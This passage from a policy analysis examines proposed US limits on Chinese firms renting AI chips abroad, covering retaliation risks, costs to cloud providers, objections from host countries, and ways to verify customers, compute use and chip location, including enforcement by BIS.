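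High American tariffs also helped provoke the restrictions, so the episode is imperfect evidence of how China reacts to export controls. A rule on rented chips would directly affect far fewer Chinese companies. But the United States suspended its rule as part of the truce, which gave Beijing a good reason to impose such restrictions again.

China's government has so far responded by protesting. In July 2026 it denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence act as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). RASA was not one of the three. The statement is weak evidence that China would retaliate with its rare earths over limits on cloud rentals in particular, since governments often protest against trade restrictions that they then tolerate. Retaliation for the whole package is more plausible, because the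 package would restrict chips, rentals and factory equipment at the same time.

#### Business costs and Chinese suppliers

Industry groups object that RASA would give BIS overly broad power. Most of the cost would fall on cloud providers, which would have to investigate their customers and turn some away. Tan adds that congressional auditors have found BIS already stretched by its work on physical exports, so it could do little of the checking itself. Tiahrt's (2026) opinion column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged lawmakers to leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry.

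Nvidia's public position has become less clear. It lobbied successfully in 2025, with White House support, to keep an earlier chip measure out of the defence bill. At the hearing on 3 December 2026 Senator Jim Banks told its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million opposing Banks's bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Faisal also reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. A ban on direct sales would therefore do little to reduce its expected revenue. Rental controls could reduce it more, because Southeast Asian data centres buy Nvidia chips partly to serve Chinese customers.

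Advanced chips are scarce for now, so other customers would probably take much of the capacity that Chinese companies had to give up. In a glut, a provider that lost a large Chinese tenant might not find a replacement. Providers would have to pay for customer checks in either case.

The more serious commercial warning is that data centres outside the United States might buy Chinese chips to avoid the rules. Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space is growing quickly, and Tan fears that countries there could adopt Chinese technical standards along with the chips. China now has few chips to export, so a data centre in Johor that gave up Nvidia chips would struggle to find enough replacements. The objection will become stronger if Chinese production grows. It is already stronger against the House text than the Senate's, because a power over every foreigner gives a Malaysian bank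 some reason to leave an American cloud, while a rule aimed at Chinese tenants gives it little.

#### What intelligence agencies might lose

American intelligence agencies may learn something about Chinese AI from cloud providers that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American providers. Providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but Tan notes they are technically able to. If these rentals stopped, the agencies would lose this source.

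The loss would be smaller than it first appears, because Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres in other countries partly to avoid American surveillance. The argument therefore mainly supports allowing rentals inside the United States. It might also justify the uneven November rule, which restricts data centres in Malaysia but not in Texas, although a customer that expects to be watched will probably do its most sensitive work elsewhere.

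Congress could also seek more information without a ban. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because providers would choose whether to report their own customers, the system would work best with companies that already took the problem seriously.

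#### Objections from host countries

An American rule on foreign data centres restricts which customers a Malaysian company may serve in Malaysia. Tan expects Southeast Asian governments to object to this extension of American authority and to the loss of business, but quotes none of them. Malaysia said it was looking into the reports about the engineers with hard drives, without defending the rentals or endorsing American limits. How strongly these governments would resist is therefore mostly a guess based on their economic interests.

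Those interests are large. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years. A host that loses a seven-year tenant when the November rule's 90-day grace period ends has a real grievance, even if it eventually finds another tenant.

On the other side, host countries need American chips and have accepted conditions to get them, as the UAE did in 2025. The November rule has also already caused much of the offence that Tan predicted. RASA's main addition, control over data centres on American soil, would not infringe any host country's authority. It would also address a fair complaint from Malaysia, that Washington forbids Malaysian companies to take business that American companies may still accept. New restrictions on smaller foreign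 rentals would add to that complaint.

Tan proposes starting narrowly, with strict identity checks for organisations on the Entity List and their affiliates, audits when a customer rents more than a set amount of computing power, and licence reviews only for clusters large enough to train leading models. This would spare most customers, but it assumes that providers can identify the real customer and add up rentals from several companies.

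### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements persist mainly because the people who hold the figures have not published them.

| Disagreement | Useful evidence | Who has it or could collect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much capacity Chinese companies rent | Customer records, and licence applications under the November rule | Cloud providers and BIS |
| Whether they can replace it | Rental prices in China and orders for Huawei chips before and after the rule | Analysts, in part |
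| Whether data centres switch to Chinese chips | Import records and chip orders in Southeast Asia | Customs agencies and market researchers |
| What American intelligence learns from rentals | A comparison with its other sources | Intelligence agencies only |
| Whether China retaliates | Rare-earth export approvals after each new rule | Importers and trade officials |

The size of the rentals should be the easiest to establish. BIS will soon have licence applications under the November rule that list customers and quantities. Even if it published only the total, Congress could judge much better how much a wider control could achieve. The total would leave out rentals in the United States and those just below the limit, unless BIS asked providers for them separately.

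Retaliation is harder to measure because Beijing rarely has only one reason for restricting exports. A slowdown in rare-earth approvals in early 2027 might be a response to the November rule, the defence bill or a dispute over tariffs. Several rounds of controls would give better evidence than one, but by then the United States would already have suffered the harm from any retaliation.

Congress has to judge how much power to give the commerce secretary over foreigners' use of American software, because no data can settle the question. The House was willing to cover every foreign user and every service, with no end date. S. 3519 would cover users from four countries and only one kind of service, IaaS, for ten years. Its limits on users and time are sensible for a new power whose costs nobody has measured, but its limit to IaaS would let the Shanghai company train its model on a managed platform.

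## Whether a provider can tell what its computers are used for

A rule on rented computing power can depend on who the customer is, how much it uses or what it computes. A cloud provider can usually measure the amount well, because it charges customers for what they use. It often knows less about who owns the customer, and it normally can't see what the customer's programs are for.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) identifies what providers already record, based on published privacy policies and six interviews with companies that rent out computing power. The table summarises these practices, which have changed little since.

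| What a rule could check | What the provider already has | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who the customer is | Names, company papers, bank details, network addresses | The real owner behind a shell company |
| How much it uses | Number and type of chips, hours billed | Chips the same customer rents elsewhere |
| What it computes | Power draw, chip activity, traffic between machines | Code, data and purpose |

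### Who the customer is

Under the November rule, a data centre operator in Johor has to establish whether a customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. To do that, the operator needs to know who owns the customer. A bank card or network address doesn't show this, and customers can falsify both.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a thorough check for companies that sell chips, and a cloud provider could follow the same steps. The seller collects the buyer's registration number, the names of its directors, subsidiaries and owners, the owners' shares, and the intended use. It then checks the names against BIS and Treasury lists, usually through a commercial service that maps links between companies, and signs a form confirming that it found no red flags or resolved any it found. Most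 exporters currently do little more than collect documents.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the thorough version of these checks as moderately effective. A commercial database can miss an owner who hides behind intermediaries, and a check made before the sale won't reveal a later change of ownership. Galeev and Sastry say false declarations about the end user were also a common way to evade CoCom's controls.

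Identity checks should work best for the largest rentals. Few customers want enough chips to train a leading model, so a provider can investigate each one as a bank investigates a risky client, even commissioning a report on its owners. A company that signs a billion-dollar contract, as Tencent did, also has trouble staying anonymous. The provider's incentives are a bigger problem, because it may lose the contract if it checks carefully. BIS's guidance forbids "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff not to let customers discuss what they want the chips for, but BIS would have to discover the practice to enforce the rule.

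### How much a customer uses

A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve in practice. A provider that can't measure utilisation can assume a typical value or estimate it from the power the chips draw.

The rentals by INF Tech and Tencent show what such a calculation can reveal. A B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If INF Tech's 2,300 chips are B200s, and both customers achieve 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the totals are:

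2,300 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵

15,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1 × 10²⁶

The next table shows how long each group of chips would need to do the computation used to train four well-known models. The computation figure for DeepSeek V3 comes from the chip-hours its developer reported, Meta published the one for Llama 3.1, and the other two are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Year | Operations used in training | Time on 2,300 B200s | Time on 15,000 B200s |
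| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 22 days | 3 days |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 18 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 7 months | 33 days |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | nearly 8 years | 14 months |

Tan's claim that 2,300 chips are enough only to adjust existing models is therefore wrong for most of the models in the table. It is fair for the largest recent ones, since 90 days on those chips would supply about 3% of the computation behind Grok 4. Leading developers generally keep secret how much computation their newest models took, but some of those models probably took more than Grok 4.

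These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same chips. Published figures also vary. Heim and colleagues wrote that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but about 38,000 would be enough at the H100's usual 16-bit speed.

A government can limit either the capacity a customer rents at one time or the total it uses over a longer period. The November rule limits capacity, which is easy to check because the contract states the number of chips. But in about five months, a customer just below the threshold could do as much computation as DeepSeek V3's training required. A limit on the total would catch this slower training, but the provider would have to keep and report records for the whole period.

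Neither kind of limit works well if a customer divides its work among several providers, because each provider sees only its own part. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. They also propose that providers report each large customer's total computing use to BIS or an auditor twice a year. That is too infrequent to stop a training run, since a customer could start and finish a 90-day run between reports.

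### What a customer computes

Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep the system running or comply with the law. Some chips can also encrypt a customer's work while it runs, a technique called confidential computing, so that the provider can't read it. But the provider can still see how many chips the customer uses, for how long, and how much electricity they draw, and training an AI model uses electricity in a distinctive pattern.

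Training a model on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running it on the same text, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. The chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle roughly once a second. Their power draw rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange.

In 2024 Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably tell large training runs from other work. They cited a program that had correctly identified which of ten model designs was being used in 95% of AI jobs. But they warned that a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a report to the government.

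Newer classifiers make fewer errors on ordinary work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded 1,404 runs of 162 programs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Once a second, they took nine readings that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. A classifier trained on these readings was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

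Even those rates would produce many false alarms at a busy provider. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training. The classifier would catch about 99 of them, but it would also flag about 300 innocent jobs, so three out of four alarms would be false. The provider would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask the customer questions, not as proof.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. Its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest disguises. They designed these knowing how an earlier version worked, and the disguises were new to the improved classifier. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because large models need many chips, but the biggest test used only eight.

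The method works only if the readings haven't been falsified. A provider can trust readings from machines it controls, but a government can't if it suspects the provider, and the operator in Johor may have more to gain from its tenant than from BIS's approval. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) therefore proposes a power meter for the whole site that the operator can't tamper with. The paper's program looks for the rhythm of training in the power readings and follows it as it speeds up or slows down, using a technique from sonar.

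On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training. Only one worked, hiding it in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still detected at least 87% of these runs when it monitored a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this method also required roughly two to four times as much computation to train an equally good model, which might deter a customer who is short of chips.

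All these results come from a model of a data centre, and nobody has shown that the meter works as well at a real one. Other computing work with a similar rhythm would also trigger the meter. An experiment that Kimpson and colleagues cite used real hardware and reached 97% accuracy, but it measured the current in the cables of individual chips millions of times a second. Inspectors would rarely get such close access.

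### Civilian and military work

Even a provider that could detect training perfectly would not know what the model is for. A company that trains a model to summarise medical records and one that trains a model to sort intercepted messages run nearly the same calculations. The two projects differ in their data, which the provider can't see, and in how the model is used afterwards.

Separating civilian from military AI work is harder than separating weather forecasting from weapons design. Forecasting and weapons programs needed similar arithmetic, but a finished forecasting program could not design a bomb. A general language model can do both civilian and military work without modification, so its developer could train it for honest commercial reasons and later give a copy to the army.

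A provider can see more of what a customer is doing when it runs more of the software itself. If it runs a chatbot for its customers, the questions and answers pass through its own software, and it can search them for signs of military use. On a managed training platform, it at least controls the software that divides up the job. It sees least when it rents out bare machines, and a customer with secrets would probably prefer those. IAPS's proposal to extend the Senate bill to managed platforms would therefore add services that are easier to monitor than those the bill already covers.

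The provider can ask customers to declare what they are doing and compare the answer with their normal business. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips would deserve a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as weak because a front company can claim a business that explains heavy use. They also point out that some of the most dangerous work, including work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computation, so a limit on the amount could miss it.

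Distinguishing between training and running a model may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart, and that trained models perform better when they use more computation to answer. The November rule covers both, but it exempts recommendation systems. ByteDance runs recommendation systems and also develops language models, so a data centre operator would have to tell which of them a group of chips was serving. Detecting training, as the experiments described above tried to do, would not be enough, because both kinds of system need it. The operator would probably have to trust what ByteDance said or insist on separate machines for each purpose.

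A government can therefore separate civilian from military customers with some success, but it can't reliably separate civilian from military computing. A rule that allows civilian computing and forbids military computing depends mostly on customers telling the truth about their work.

### The provider and the resident engineer

The Western engineers who monitored computers in Soviet institutes faced a similar problem under very different conditions. The middle column of the table below is based on the terms the Pentagon-led task force drafted for Intourist.

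| | Resident engineer, 1970s | Provider of bare machines today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work to watch | One customer with a declared task | Many customers running any software |
| Records | Monthly account of computer time | Automatic records of chips, hours and often power |
| Access to programs | Documentation for every program | Normally none |
| Response to misuse | Withdraw staff and spare parts | End the service at once |
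| What the customer keeps | The computer | Finished models and other results |

The provider has better records than the engineer did and can penalize misuse much faster. But Intourist had to document its programs, and its bookings followed a pattern, which gave the engineer an advantage the provider lacks. A provider could gain part of this advantage by requiring its largest customers to declare each major job and run it on reserved machines, where unexpected activity would stand out. Ordinary customers would find that intrusive, but it seems reasonable for the few that rent thousands of chips.

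A provider can also end the service too late, because the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded, whereas a misused computer in Cold War Moscow might eventually have broken down.

The experts who rejected the Cyber 76 worried that even a small share of a very fast machine would be valuable. The same worry applies to large clusters. If Tencent's 15,000 chips spent 5% of their time on hidden work for 90 days, the hidden work would total about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek V3's training took. A provider that checked only whether most of the work matched the customer's declaration would miss it.

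### Where the chips are

Chips that report their location would help BIS catch smugglers. Each advanced AI chip holds a secret digital key that identifies it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

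If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is some 3,800 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic can delay it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that several servers together can estimate the position more closely. The added precision matters most near the border of a restricted country.

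Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. They rate the method as highly effective. *Tracking AI Chips*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, finds that location checks would produce useful leads at a manageable cost, but that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. CSET's view is more convincing, because the method can't follow chips in transit or in a warehouse, and somebody who gained control of a server could fake the results. CSET would send inspectors to follow up suspicious readings.

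The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced chips sold abroad. The semiconductor industry's trade association called its requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster had no written confirmation, and Nvidia did not comment.

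On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software checks the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

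BIS could also ask an owner to send in particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, within a day or two. If a share m of the chips has gone missing and BIS asks for n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Nvidia could not account for about 37% of the processors that Megaspeed imported. If those chips had left Megaspeed's sites, asking the company to account for ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of revealing that at least one was missing. To make such requests, BIS would need a register of where each chip is supposed to be, which it does not have.

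Location checks don't detect rentals, however, because a chip that ByteDance rents in Johor is where its owner says it is. The checks can confirm how many chips a data centre has, which helps BIS enforce a limit on quantity, but they don't show who is using the chips.

### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

BIS has a small budget for the work these rules create, and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, and they doubt that even this would be enough. They wrote before the November rule made BIS responsible for supervising large rentals as well as shipments.

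They would leave most of the checking to exporters, cloud providers and independent auditors, and let BIS investigate the suspicious cases. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet, so BIS depends heavily on companies that profit from the sales and rentals they are supposed to check. The Bucy report made the same complaint about computer makers in 1976. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the location servers to avoid this conflict of interest, whereas Nvidia is using its own software.

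Inspectors also need enough training and time to look closely. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers, after sending the real ones to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works. This takes longer than reading labels but would have exposed the copies.
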